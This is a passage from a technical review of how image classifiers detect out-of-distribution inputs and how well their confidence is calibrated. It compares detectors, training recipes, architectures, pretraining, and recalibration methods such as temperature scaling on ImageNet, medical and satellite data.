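If accuracy fell from 76% to 56% and the two AUROCs stayed the same, the overall AUROC would drop from 85.2% to 80.6% for MSP and from 87.9% to 86.9% for nearest neighbour, but would not change for GRAM. This helps explain why detection improved steeply with accuracy for MSP in the lower range but only modestly for nearest neighbour.

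The same table shows a trade-off between the two tasks that Jaeger and colleagues distinguish. GRAM is the best of the three at separating misclassified ID images from OOD images, but it cannot detect misclassification. A system that has to catch both misclassified ID images and OOD images may need two scores.

### How mixing images changes features and logits

Accuracy cannot explain the fall at the upper end, because MixUp and CutMix both raise accuracy but harm most detectors. Like MixUp, CutMix mixes two images and their labels, but it pastes part of one image into the other instead of blending them. TorchVision 2 uses both, along with stronger augmentation, weight averaging during training, and label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct class to the others.

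Mixed labels probably discourage large logits. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the correct class's logit rises above the rest, but if the label is 60% dog and 40% cat, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, which requires a gap between the two logits of only ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

Krumpl and colleagues compared the features of four networks and found that MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 progressively compress them, making the feature vectors shorter and less spread out. The share of features close to zero is more than a hundred times as large in TorchVision 2 as in the original network. The largest logits also fall into a narrower range and overlap more between ID and OOD images.

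The effect on detection is large. The table shows two detectors' false positive rates at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, using wildlife photographs from iNaturalist as the OOD data. Lower is better, and random guessing would score 95%.

| Training recipe | Largest logit | ReAct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| MixUp | 57.7 | 40.5 |
| CutMix | 70.9 | 58.5 |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5 | 88.6 |

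ReAct, which caps the highest activations, is much better than the largest logit on the original network but worse on networks trained with the newer recipes. In the original network, the average activation is nearly constant for ID images but lower and more variable for OOD images, and the cap affects OOD images more. The newer recipes change this pattern, so the cap no longer separates the two groups well.

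Nearest neighbour, relative Mahalanobis and GRAM are more stable across training recipes because they use distances or statistical relations between features, which depend less on the size of individual activations. GRAM's average AUROC over all recipes was 1.7 points below its result on the original network. For fDBD, which uses the distance from the features to the decision boundaries, the difference was 2.2 points.

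*OpenOOD v1.5* concluded that augmentation helps detection, which is compatible with these results. For example, AugMix raised the near-OOD AUROC of ASH on ImageNet from 78.2% to 82.2%. AugMix never mixes different images or their labels, and it also did well in the study by Krumpl and colleagues. Other recipes made detection worse, especially those that mix images and labels from different classes. Even mixing labels need not be harmful if the network also trains on the original images. RegMixup does this, and its mean AUROC was 88.1%, compared with 84.1% for MixUp.

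### How much depends on matching detector and recipe

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to find out where the differences come from. This splits the variance in AUROC into parts due to the detector, the recipe, the kind of OOD data and their interactions. An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose detector A scores 90% with one recipe and 80% with another, while detector B scores 80% and 90%. Both detectors average 85%, and so do both recipes, so all the variance comes from the interaction between detector and recipe.

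| Source of variance | Share (%) |
|---|---:|
| Kind of OOD data | 34.2 |
| Recipe and detector together | 21.1 |
| Recipe alone | 9.7 |
| Detector alone | 7.1 |
| Detector and kind of OOD data together | 5.3 |
| Recipe and kind of OOD data together | 3.4 |
| All three together | 8.7 |
| Remainder | 10.6 |

The interaction between recipe and detector accounts for 21.1% of the variance, three times as much as the choice of detector alone. With 56 recipes and 21 detectors, some of that share would appear even without a real interaction. The F-value, which compares an effect with the remaining variation, gives a rough estimate of how much. It is 8.47 for recipe and detector, so the remaining variation would account for only about 2.5 of the 21.1 percentage points. It is 1.16 for the three-way interaction, so the remaining variation could account for nearly all of that interaction's 8.7%.

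These shares also depend on which datasets the analysis includes. Without the near-OOD datasets, on which all the detectors struggle, the combination of recipe and detector accounts for about a third of the variance. Without the far-OOD datasets, its share falls to 16.5%. The exact share is therefore specific to this benchmark, but the effect is substantial in every version of the analysis.

A detector's average rank is of limited use when its performance depends this much on the data and the training recipe. SCALE, which rescales activations, had the best mean rank over the 56 networks, at 5.15 out of 21. But its results varied widely, and like ASH and ReAct, it did best or nearly best on the original recipe. Researchers usually develop detectors on that recipe, so they may have unknowingly tuned them to its peculiarities. GRAM had a slightly worse mean rank of 6.54 but was more consistent.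 It scored only 61.7% on near-OOD data for ImageNet in *OpenOOD v1.5*, but Krumpl and colleagues used a different implementation that follows the original method more closely.

Krumpl and colleagues consider the leading detectors in established benchmarks reliable for networks trained with the original recipe. For heavily regularised networks, they recommend detectors such as nearest neighbour, GRAM and relative Mahalanobis, or testing detectors on the specific network. Results were similar on four Vision Transformers, where distance-based detectors held up better than those that reshape activations, but four networks are too few to rank the detectors reliably.

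CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both contain ordinary photographs, yet the best detector on one can be among the worst on the other. Neither *OpenOOD v1.5* nor the studies of label errors and training recipes ranked detectors on medical scans, so their results give a hospital little basis for choosing a detector.

### Whether detectors measure the wrong thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores cannot solve the problem. A classifier learns only what it needs to tell its training classes apart. One trained to separate cars from trucks will confidently call a dog a truck if the dog happens to share the features the classifier uses to recognise trucks. Confidence measures how sure the classifier is about which known class to choose, and feature distance measures how unusual the image's features are. Neither measures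 whether the image comes from a different distribution, because an ambiguous ID image can have low confidence and an OOD image can have ordinary features.

A ResNet-18 trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks illustrates the problem. Its features for dogs overlap heavily with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis detector separates dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

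Li and colleagues then measured how much of the failure comes from the features themselves. For four networks trained on ImageNet, they fitted a linear classifier to separate ID features from OOD features, using labelled examples of both. Even with these labels, which no real detector has in advance, the classifier made many errors on the harder OOD data. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible, which is too strong because a non-linear detector might separate features that a linear one cannot. Still, the test suggests that the networks discard some of the information a detector would need.

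Another part of the failure comes from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that worked best for a given OOD dataset, the AUROC of Mahalanobis rose by more than ten points on average. However, the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing the right ones requires knowing what kind of OOD data to expect. This also helps explain why rankings change in general, since each detector weights different properties of the features and logits, and which are useful depends on the OOD data.

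An indirect measure can still be useful if it usually tracks what one wants to know. All 21 detectors that Krumpl and colleagues tested on the original ResNet-50 separated OOD images from misclassified ID images better than chance. ASH reached 95.7% on far-OOD data for ImageNet. Li and colleagues accept that detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, so the disagreement is largely about whether detectors are reliable on unknown kinds of OOD data.

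Another reply is that networks can learn more than what separates their classes. DINOv2 learned its features from a large collection of unlabelled images. With only a linear classifier added for ImageNet, it beat a supervised transformer of the same size in every detection test in *OpenOOD v1.5*. Li and colleagues object that larger models and more data still don't train a network to recognise OOD inputs. The DINOv2 result is compatible with this objection, but it shows that part of the error comes from how a network learned its features and that different training can reduce it.

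Tajwar and colleagues had drawn a more practical conclusion from the same inconsistency, that researchers should define narrower problems instead of looking for one detector for all OOD data. Their advice is most convincing when users can say what kinds of unfamiliar input they expect. It helps less with unexpected images that closely resemble the known classes. The best combination in *OpenOOD v1.5* had an AUROC of 82.2% on near-OOD data for ImageNet, so it would put more than one in six pairs of ID and OOD images in the wrong order.

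## How architecture and pretraining affect calibration

Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 ResNet-50 networks and found ECEs from under 2% to over 41%. A calibration result for one trained network may therefore not hold for others with the same architecture. This complicates a long-running dispute about whether newer networks are better calibrated. Large networks looked overconfident in 2017, some of the most accurate models were among the best calibrated in 2021, and several newer ones were underconfident by 2025. Architecture, pretraining and training recipes all changed over those years, and none of these comparisons varied all three separately.

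### Overconfidence in larger networks

Neural networks from around 2005 usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that networks of their time were usually not well calibrated. The paper compares LeNet, a five-layer convolutional network from 1998, with much deeper networks. The table gives ECE in percent.

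| Network | Layers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LeNet | 5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| DenseNet | 40 | 3.3 | 10.4 |
| Wide ResNet | 32 | 4.5 | 15.0 |
| ResNet | 110 | 4.6 | 16.5 |

The deeper networks were much worse calibrated than LeNet on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 the DenseNet was calibrated nearly as well as LeNet. Part of the reason is that a network's error rate limits how overconfident it can be. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so in any bin it can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. Averaged over all bins, overconfidence is therefore at most the overall error rate, which is much lower on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a 152-layer ResNet got only 1.98% of the images wrong and had an ECE of 0.44%.

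Guo and colleagues also changed one feature of a network at a time. On CIFAR-100, ECE grew substantially when they made ResNets deeper with 64 filters in every layer, and when they made them wider with the depth fixed at 14 layers. Adding batch normalisation to a six-layer network made it slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Strengthening weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept reducing ECE well past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

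Their explanation is that a large network can keep lowering its training loss (NLL) by becoming more confident, even after it classifies almost every training image correctly. Suppose a two-class network assigns 0.90 confidence to every answer and is right on all its training images and 80% of its test images. Doubling its logits raises the confidence to 0.988 without changing any answers, so its training loss falls while its test accuracy stays at 80%.

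| | Confidence 0.90 | Confidence 0.988 |
|---|---:|---:|
| NLL on training images | 0.105 | 0.012 |
| NLL on test images | 0.545 | 0.891 |
| Signed gap on test images | +0.10 | +0.19 |

Training therefore favours the larger logits, even though they make the test probabilities worse. Guo and colleagues observed something similar in a 110-layer ResNet. Late in training, it overfitted on NLL, so its probabilities got worse while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. They do not claim to prove that size or weak regularisation causes miscalibration, and their depth and width experiments used only one dataset.

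### Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers

Four years later, Minderer and colleagues tested whether the trend had continued by comparing 180 image classifiers from 16 families on ImageNet and shifted versions of it. Three families stood out as both accurate and well calibrated. Vision Transformers (ViT) divide an image into patches and process them with an architecture designed for language. MLP-Mixers use only fully connected layers. BiT networks are ResNets pretrained on large labelled datasets.

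Larger models were still slightly worse calibrated within most families. In one pair of Vision Transformers, the larger had an ECE of 0.017 and the smaller 0.010, but the larger also had a much lower error rate (11.8% against 19.4%). Size could not explain the differences between families. The Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT at any given accuracy, and making a BiT network larger or smaller did not close that gap.

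Minderer and colleagues tested how the amount of pretraining affects calibration by comparing BiT networks pretrained on datasets of very different sizes and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives the networks' ECE after temperature scaling, which removes average over- or underconfidence.

| Network | 1.3 million images | 12.8 million images | 300 million images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BiT, 50 layers | 0.0185 | 0.0182 | 0.0185 |
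| BiT, 101 layers, three times as wide | 0.0272 | 0.0311 | 0.0236 |

More data made the networks more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. These networks also differed in how long they trained, so Minderer and colleagues ran further tests that changed only the number of images or only the number of training steps. The number of images again made no significant difference to calibration. Longer pretraining of the larger network reduced its error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028.

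Model size and amount of pretraining did not explain the differences in calibration, so they concluded that architecture was probably a major cause. They speculated that convolutional networks are worse calibrated because these networks have built-in assumptions about how pixels relate in space. But they varied pretraining only in BiT, which is convolutional. All the Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers in the comparison had large-scale pretraining, so the results cannot show whether these architectures would be as well calibrated without it.

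The kind of pretraining also seems to matter. SimCLR is a ResNet pretrained without labels, and ResNeXt-WSL is a related convolutional network pretrained to predict social media hashtags. At the same accuracy, both tended to be worse calibrated than ResNets trained on ordinary labels. CLIP, which learned from captions and classified ImageNet without fine-tuning, was well calibrated for its accuracy. The differences in calibration between networks of similar design weaken the case for architecture as the main cause.

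On corrupted images, ECE rose with corruption severity for most model families, but more slowly for Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers. The effect of model size also reversed, with larger models in most families keeping their calibration better than smaller ones.

Differences in calibration within a family may matter less in practice than differences in accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT networks in a hypothetical setting where each wrong answer carries a penalty and leaving an image to a person carries a smaller one. The larger network had an error rate eight percentage points lower, while the smaller had an ECE 0.009 lower. The larger network had the lower total penalty unless the user left more than about 70% of the images to a person.

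### Underconfidence in newer models

Hekler and colleagues examined a later generation of models. They tested six trained models on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it: 19 kinds of corruption at five severities each, plus ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A. They call ResNet, Swin and ViT traditional and the other three models current-generation.

| Model | Type | Pretraining before ImageNet | Change in ECE on ImageNetV2 |
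|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | None | Rose |
| Swin-S3-B | Transformer | None | Rose |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | ImageNet-21k | Rose |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | ImageNet-22k | Fell |
| BEiT-B/16 | Transformer | ImageNet-22k, first by filling in hidden parts of images | Fell |
| EVA-S/14 | Transformer | ImageNet-22k, by filling in hidden parts of images | Fell |

(ImageNet-21k and ImageNet-22k are two names for essentially the same collection, the full ImageNet with about 14 million images.)

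On ordinary ImageNet images, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while ViT had 81.8% and 0.038. Minderer and colleagues had found the opposite. The newer models were underconfident, unlike the overconfident models of 2017. As corruption became more severe, their ECE fell along with their accuracy.

These models were initially underconfident, which offset the usual rise in confidence relative to accuracy. ConvNeXt was underconfident enough to offset a large rise. If it was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence on clean images was 9.4 points below its accuracy, so its ECE would return to its original value only if its accuracy fell almost 19 points more than its confidence.

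Hekler and colleagues also found that the gap moved less in the newer models than in the older ones. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shift. The newer models may therefore be more robust regardless of where their gap started, though the gap could have moved less partly because they lost less accuracy. ImageNet-A also puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage because it consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

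Minderer and colleagues had already seen ECE fall under shift in one family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent. This family was strongly underconfident on clean images and was the only one in their study trained with label smoothing. They described such models as "simply biased towards a high level of distribution shift" rather than better calibrated in general. After temperature scaling removed the initial underconfidence, the family's ECE rose with shift severity, as it did in every other family.

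### Reversal on medical images

Hekler and colleagues then fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT on four medical datasets.

| Dataset | Images | Classes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of children, for pneumonia | 5,586 | 2 |
| Photographs of skin lesions | 10,015 | 7 |
| Retinal scans | 109,309 | 4 |

The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolution suits medical images because it detects local patterns, such as edges and textures, at several scales, but they did not test this explanation. The convolutional networks' higher accuracy may explain some of their better calibration, since confidence cannot exceed 100% and a model that makes fewer errors therefore cannot be as overconfident.

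The result is still some evidence that architecture matters on medical images. ResNet and ConvNeXt come from different generations and had different amounts of pretraining, so convolution is the main thing they share. But with only two networks of each type, another difference between the pairs could explain the result.

Hekler and colleagues also applied 15 kinds of corruption to the skin images, including some that occur in clinics, such as black corners or written characters. ECE now rose with the error rate in all four models. BEiT's accuracy and calibration deteriorated least, but ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy under corruption.

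### Similar pretraining data or the training recipe

Hekler and colleagues infer from this reversal that the newer models' robustness on ImageNet comes from their training, not their architecture. They attribute it mostly to pretraining on large amounts of similar data. ImageNet-22k contains the same kinds of photographs as ImageNet but nothing that resembles a skin lesion under a dermatoscope.

ConvNeXt and BEiT had the same architectures in both experiments, so it is reasonable to infer that architecture alone cannot make ECE fall under shift. The inference that pretraining on similar photographs is enough to make it fall is much weaker, because ViT was also pretrained on the full ImageNet and its ECE rose on ImageNetV2.

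Moving from ImageNet to skin lesions also changed much more than the similarity of the pretraining data. The final training used about a hundredth as many images, and seven classes instead of a thousand. Hekler and colleagues downloaded the ImageNet models already trained but fine-tuned the medical models themselves, first adjusting only a new last layer and then the whole network. Any of these changes could have removed the underconfidence. As Guo and colleagues described, a large network that learns a small dataset almost perfectly can reduce its loss further by becoming more confident. If the fine-tuned models were no longer underconfident on clean skin images, their ECE would probably rise under corruption whatever data they were pretrained on.

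Hekler and colleagues acknowledge that architecture, augmentation, regularisation, and the scale and diversity of pretraining could each contribute to the underconfidence. Separating their effects would require training many large models, changing one factor at a time, which they considered beyond the scope of their study.

Other experiments show that the training recipe alone can make a network underconfident. Label smoothing replaces the usual training target, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, with

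target(c) = (1 − λ) · 1(c = y) + λ / C

where C is the number of classes and λ sets the strength. With λ = 0.05 and 17 classes, the target for the correct class is 0.953, so a network that gives it a probability of 0.99 is penalised for being too confident. Minderer and colleagues trained the same EfficientNet with different amounts of smoothing and tested it on corrupted ImageNet images. More smoothing lowered confidence, and the amount that gave the lowest ECE depended on the severity of the corruption. They conclude that smoothing can suit a network to a particular level of shift but does not improve its calibration across levels.

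The comparison by Krumpl and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their ResNet-50 trained with TorchVision 2, which uses label smoothing and mixed labels, had an ECE of 41.3% but an error rate of only 19.1%. Overconfidence can account for at most 19.1 points of that ECE, so at least 22.2 points must be underconfidence. This older convolutional architecture, trained on ImageNet alone, became far more underconfident than ConvNeXt, so neither a new architecture nor large-scale pretraining is needed to produce underconfidence.

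Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found the corresponding trade-off under natural shift. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms from a different scanner, chest X-rays from another source and animals at new camera traps. One of their recipes combined label smoothing with entropy regularisation, which rewards the network for spreading its probability over several classes:

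loss = cross-entropy − α · entropy of the predicted probabilities

They used the same strengths on every task, λ = 0.05 and α = 0.1. Among networks trained from scratch and not recalibrated, combining the two techniques gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two photo datasets, Living17 and Entity30, the combination halved the ECE of ordinary training. Neither technique alone was as consistent. The training recipes had similar accuracy, so the improvement came mainly from lower confidence.

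When Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models instead, the combined recipe was best under shift on six tasks but worsened ID calibration on some of them. Given the signed gap, we would expect this from a recipe that lowers confidence everywhere. It helps most when the shift would otherwise leave the model overconfident, and may harm a model that was already well calibrated on ID data.

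### Pretraining against training from scratch

Although the amount of pretraining made little difference to BiT, some pretraining may still be better than none. Roschewitz and colleagues compared classifiers fine-tuned from four pretrained models (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE) with six architectures trained from scratch. CLIP and SigLIP learned from captioned images, while DINOv2 and MAE learned from unlabelled ones, in MAE's case by reconstructing hidden parts of them. For medical tasks, the researchers added BioMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images and text.

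The pretrained models were substantially better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, even when those networks had been recalibrated with a method designed for shifted data. The advantage was largest in the Brier score, which also reflects the pretrained models' higher accuracy, but it appeared in ECE as well. Because the pretrained models were larger, Roschewitz and colleagues compared model sizes separately, and they attribute the improvement to pretraining rather than size.

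Architecture may still contribute to the differences in calibration, because five of the six networks trained from scratch were convolutional, whereas DINOv2 and MAE are transformers. The published averages also combine several pretrained models, so they do not show whether learning from captions or from unlabelled images is better for calibration.

These results are compatible with those of Minderer and colleagues, who compared pretraining datasets of different sizes. Every BiT network finished its training on 1.3 million ImageNet images, which may be enough that the size of the pretraining dataset matters little for calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues instead compared pretraining with none at all, often on much smaller datasets.

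In their medical tasks, pretraining helped on mammograms and retinal photographs, even though most of the pretrained models had learned mainly from everyday images. Hekler and colleagues had no medical models trained from scratch, so they could not observe this benefit. Pretraining on dissimilar images may therefore improve calibration under shift without making ECE fall as the shift gets worse.

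Adler and colleagues (2026), in a paper also titled *Beyond Accuracy*, found a similar advantage in time series forecasting. They compared five pretrained models with two competitive baselines. The pretrained models were consistently better calibrated and were not systematically over- or underconfident.

### Calibration rankings on satellite images

Satellite images allow a more direct test of whether pretraining on similar data helps. In *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) compared 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into features. Eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images and seven on everyday photographs. The other was an untrained baseline that used random convolutional features.

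They left the encoders unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of each, using the same procedure for all of them. Four datasets required a label for each image, such as a type of land use, and five required a label for each pixel. They added sensor noise and motion blur to all nine datasets, and artificial cloud to the four classification datasets, each at five severities. The table shows results for some of the encoders, averaged over the four classification datasets. The last three columns give ECE at the middle severity.

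| Encoder | Pretraining images | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Cloud | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Panopticon | Satellite | 0.881 | 0.023 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Clay | Satellite | 0.849 | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| TerraMind | Satellite | 0.869 | 0.027 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| ViT-L/16 | Everyday | 0.870 | 0.020 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Everyday | 0.854 | 0.048 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
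| Swin-Tiny | Everyday | 0.835 | 0.064 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Mean of eight | Satellite | 0.847 | 0.034 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Mean of seven | Everyday | 0.839 | 0.038 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

The two groups were almost equal on clean images. Under corruption, the satellite-trained encoders had the higher average ECE in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, and they were overconfident. They were also no more accurate. Pretraining on similar images therefore did not protect calibration or accuracy from corruption here, although Hekler and colleagues' explanation might lead one to expect that it would.

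Clean calibration was almost no guide to calibration under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues measured how well rankings carried over with Kendall's τ, which considers every pair of encoders:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Between clean images and the middle severity of cloud, τ for the accuracy ranking of the 16 encoders was 0.39, meaning that about 83 of the 120 pairs of encoders kept their order. For ECE, τ was 0.07, meaning that about 64 pairs kept their order, when chance would give 60. The ECE rankings at the middle and highest severities of cloud agreed well with each other (τ = 0.72), so the ranking did not become random under shift.

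The clean ranking is probably unreliable. Clean ECEs ranged only from 0.020 to 0.064, and three of the four test sets had about 1,000 images, so small measurement errors could change the order. Each τ is also uncertain because there are only 16 encoders. The stronger evidence is that agreement with the clean ranking declined as severity increased for all three kinds of corruption.

Swin-Tiny had the highest ECE on clean images but by far the lowest under cloud. Underconfidence on clean images would explain this, as it does for ConvNeXt on ImageNet. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images raised Swin-Tiny's ECE under cloud by 0.069, as expected if it had removed that underconfidence. Under motion blur, Swin-Tiny's ECE was in the middle of the 16 models, so its advantage depended on the type of corruption.

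Sensor noise disrupted the accuracy ranking too. At the middle severity, τ was only 0.05 for accuracy, and average accuracy had fallen from 0.84 to 0.15. Few people would use any of the encoders at that accuracy, so their order matters little. Motion blur is more informative because average accuracy was still 0.66 at the middle severity. At that level of blur, the satellite-trained encoders had an average ECE more than twice that of the others.

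On the datasets with a label for each pixel, sensor noise also disrupted both rankings. At the lowest severity, τ was about 0.57 for calibration and 0.42 for accuracy, which was measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions. By the middle severity, the calibration ranking was almost unrelated to the ranking on clean data.

Changing the amount of labelled data had a similar effect on uncorrupted images. When Lehmann and colleagues trained the small classifiers on 1% of the available images instead of 75%, the accuracy ranking on the four classification datasets stayed much the same (τ = 0.75) but the calibration ranking did not (τ = 0.28).

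They offer a possible reason for the satellite-trained encoders' overconfidence. If an encoder's features hardly change when cloud covers the image, the classifier on top receives nearly the same input and remains about as confident, even though the features have lost information it needs. They compared the arrangement of the features before and after corruption, using a similarity measure that equals 1 if the arrangement is unchanged. The average was 0.82 for satellite-trained encoders and 0.61 for the others. With satellite-trained encoders, 14% of the test images had features that moved a lot and were labelled wrongly with more than 90% confidence, compared with 6% for the others.

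Encoders with more rigid features also tended to have a larger increase in ECE. The correlation was positive in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, with a median of 0.39. However, only six of the correlations were statistically significant, and all 15 came from the same encoders. Rigidity also cannot be the whole explanation, because Panopticon has rigid features but the fewest confident errors of this kind.

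The two groups differed in architecture, size and training recipe as well as in pretraining images. Training on everyday photographs often includes artificial blur and colour changes, while the satellite-trained encoders were mostly trained on cropped, flipped or partly hidden images. Training with blur and colour changes could explain some of the difference in calibration. The lack of cloudy images in many satellite collections cannot explain all of it, because the difference also appeared under blur and noise. Lehmann and colleagues did not fine-tune any encoder, so the results may not apply to models trained like those of Hekler and colleagues. A fairer test of whether similar pretraining data affects calibration would be to pretrain one architecture with the same recipe, once on satellite images and once on everyday photographs, and then fine-tune both models on the same task.

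## Recalibration and ensembles under shift

Recalibration adjusts a poorly calibrated model's probabilities using held-out data, without retraining the model. This usually works on in-distribution (ID) data, but it can make calibration worse under shift. Most remedies that help under shift lower confidence more than is justified on ID data, so they tend to harm calibration there.

### Why a temperature fitted on clean data can fail

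Researchers fit the temperature T, which divides all the logits, on labelled images that the network did not see in training, choosing the value that minimises the NLL:

T* = argmin_T −(1/n) · Σ_i log p_i(y_i; T)

Setting the derivative to zero gives a condition on averages:

(1/n) · Σ_i z_i(y_i) = (1/n) · Σ_i Σ_c p_i(c; T) · z_i(c)

The left side is the average logit of the true class, and the right side is what that average would be if the scaled probabilities were correct. With two classes and the same confidence on every image, the condition reduces to confidence equaling accuracy. The condition holds only for the images used to fit T.

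Take the invented underconfident model from the discussion of the signed gap, which had a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.88 on clean data. If it has two classes and gives every image the same confidence, then

T = ln(0.80 / 0.20) / ln(0.88 / 0.12) = 1.386 / 1.992 ≈ 0.70

Dividing the logits by T = 0.70 raises confidence on clean data to 0.88, as intended. On shifted data, where accuracy is 0.72, it raises confidence from 0.74 to 0.82, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 0.02 to 0.10.

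The other model in that example started out overconfident, and for it the same procedure helps.

| Model | T | Clean gap, before | Clean gap, after | Shifted gap, before | Shifted gap, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Underconfident at first | 0.70 | −0.08 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.10 |
| Overconfident at first | 1.23 | +0.04 | 0.00 | +0.14 | +0.09 |

After temperature scaling, the two models have almost the same gap under shift, because scaling removes the gap each model started with but not the extra overconfidence that the shift causes. Whether scaling helps under shift therefore depends on the sign of the starting gap. The first model needed a T of about 1.11 to be calibrated on the shifted data, which would have lowered its confidence, but calibrating it on the clean data required raising its confidence.

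### Recalibrated networks on shifted images

Hekler and colleagues fitted the temperature on a random tenth of the ImageNet validation images and tested on the rest. Temperature scaling cut expected calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and from 0.038 to 0.021 for the Vision Transformer, but hardly changed it for Swin.

The benefit of temperature scaling on corrupted images shrank as severity rose. It raised the ECE of EVA, one of the newer, underconfident models, by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. It also raised EVA's ECE on ImageNetV2, a much milder shift. ConvNeXt still benefited on ImageNetV2 but not on the harder ImageNet-A. ResNet and ViT, which were initially overconfident, improved on both. The newer models still generally had a lower ECE after recalibration than the older ones, so a rise in ECE alone is not a reason to choose an older model.

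Temperature scaling adjusts confidence with a single number, and Hekler and colleagues also tested three more flexible methods. Ensemble temperature scaling mixes the scaled probabilities with the original ones and with a uniform distribution. Isotonic regression fits a rising function from old probabilities to new ones, and spline calibration fits a smooth curve. On clean ImageNet images, isotonic regression and splines beat temperature scaling for all six models. But a closer fit to clean data does not help when corruption changes the relation between confidence and accuracy. The lead of both methods narrowed on corrupted images, and for ViT at the highest severity they did worse than temperature scaling. All four methods raised EVA's ECE at severities 4 and 5.

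The best method also changed with the dataset. Recalibration worked about as well on skin lesions as on ImageNet, but less well on the other three medical datasets. The two temperature methods were the most reliable across the four medical datasets. Flexible methods may have had too little data to fit on the 780 breast ultrasound images, but this cannot explain the result on more than 100,000 retinal scans.

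In *Beyond Accuracy*, the study of satellite images, Lehmann and colleagues fitted T on 400 clean images per dataset and never refitted it. At the middle severity of artificial cloud, temperature scaling raised average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite-trained encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those trained on everyday photographs. ECE rose for ten of the 16 encoders and fell for six, with the largest rise for Swin-Tiny (0.069) and the largest fall for Prithvi (0.066). Prithvi was still badly overconfident after scaling, because its ECE under cloud had been 0.59.

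The results look better on average NLL, but one encoder makes that average misleading. Under the heaviest cloud, temperature scaling lowered NLL by about 0.31 on average over the 16 encoders. Nearly all of this drop comes from Prithvi, whose NLL fell by 4.9. Without Prithvi, the average change is close to zero, and NLL rose for half of the encoders.

Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the small linear classifier on top of each encoder with a Gaussian process, which represents uncertainty about the classifier itself. This roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy, but raised average ECE on clean images from 0.036 to 0.108. Their first version also gave unstable results for several encoders.

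Rescaling cannot solve part of the problem. Lehmann and colleagues measured how much discarding the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence improves accuracy. The gain shrank towards zero as corruption became more severe, and for a few encoders it turned slightly negative. Confidence had become about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. Temperature scaling changes the ranking of predictions by confidence little, or not at all with two classes, so it could at best make the average confidence correct.

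Models that predict numbers have the same difficulty. Dale, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Active Learning Fails*, trained models to predict properties of materials after removing every compound containing a particular element. Without fluorine in training, one model's mean error in formation energy was 0.036 on familiar compounds and 1.091 on compounds containing fluorine. A correction that fits error bars to the smaller errors cannot also fit errors 30 times as large. In these tests, the original error bars reflected the true uncertainty on unfamiliar data better than recalibrated ones. Recalibration also generally failed to reduce the amount of new data a model needed when choosing which materials to learn from next.

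### Fitting on images that belong to no class

If shift usually makes models more overconfident, a user could compensate in advance by fitting the temperature T on data that is harder than the familiar data alone. Roschewitz and colleagues tested a simple way to do this on eight tasks with natural shifts.

| Task | Classes | Shifted test data |
|---|---:|---|
| Living17 | 17 | Other subpopulations of the same classes |
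| Entity30 | 30 | Other subpopulations of the same classes |
| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | 2 | Hospitals with different staining |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | Another collection, with different scanners, patients and disease rates |
| Retinal photographs | 5 | Other countries and equipment |
| Mammograms, for breast density | 4 | Other scanners |
| Animals at camera traps (iWildCam) | 182 | New locations |
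| DomainNet | 345 | Clip art, paintings, drawings and infographics instead of photographs |

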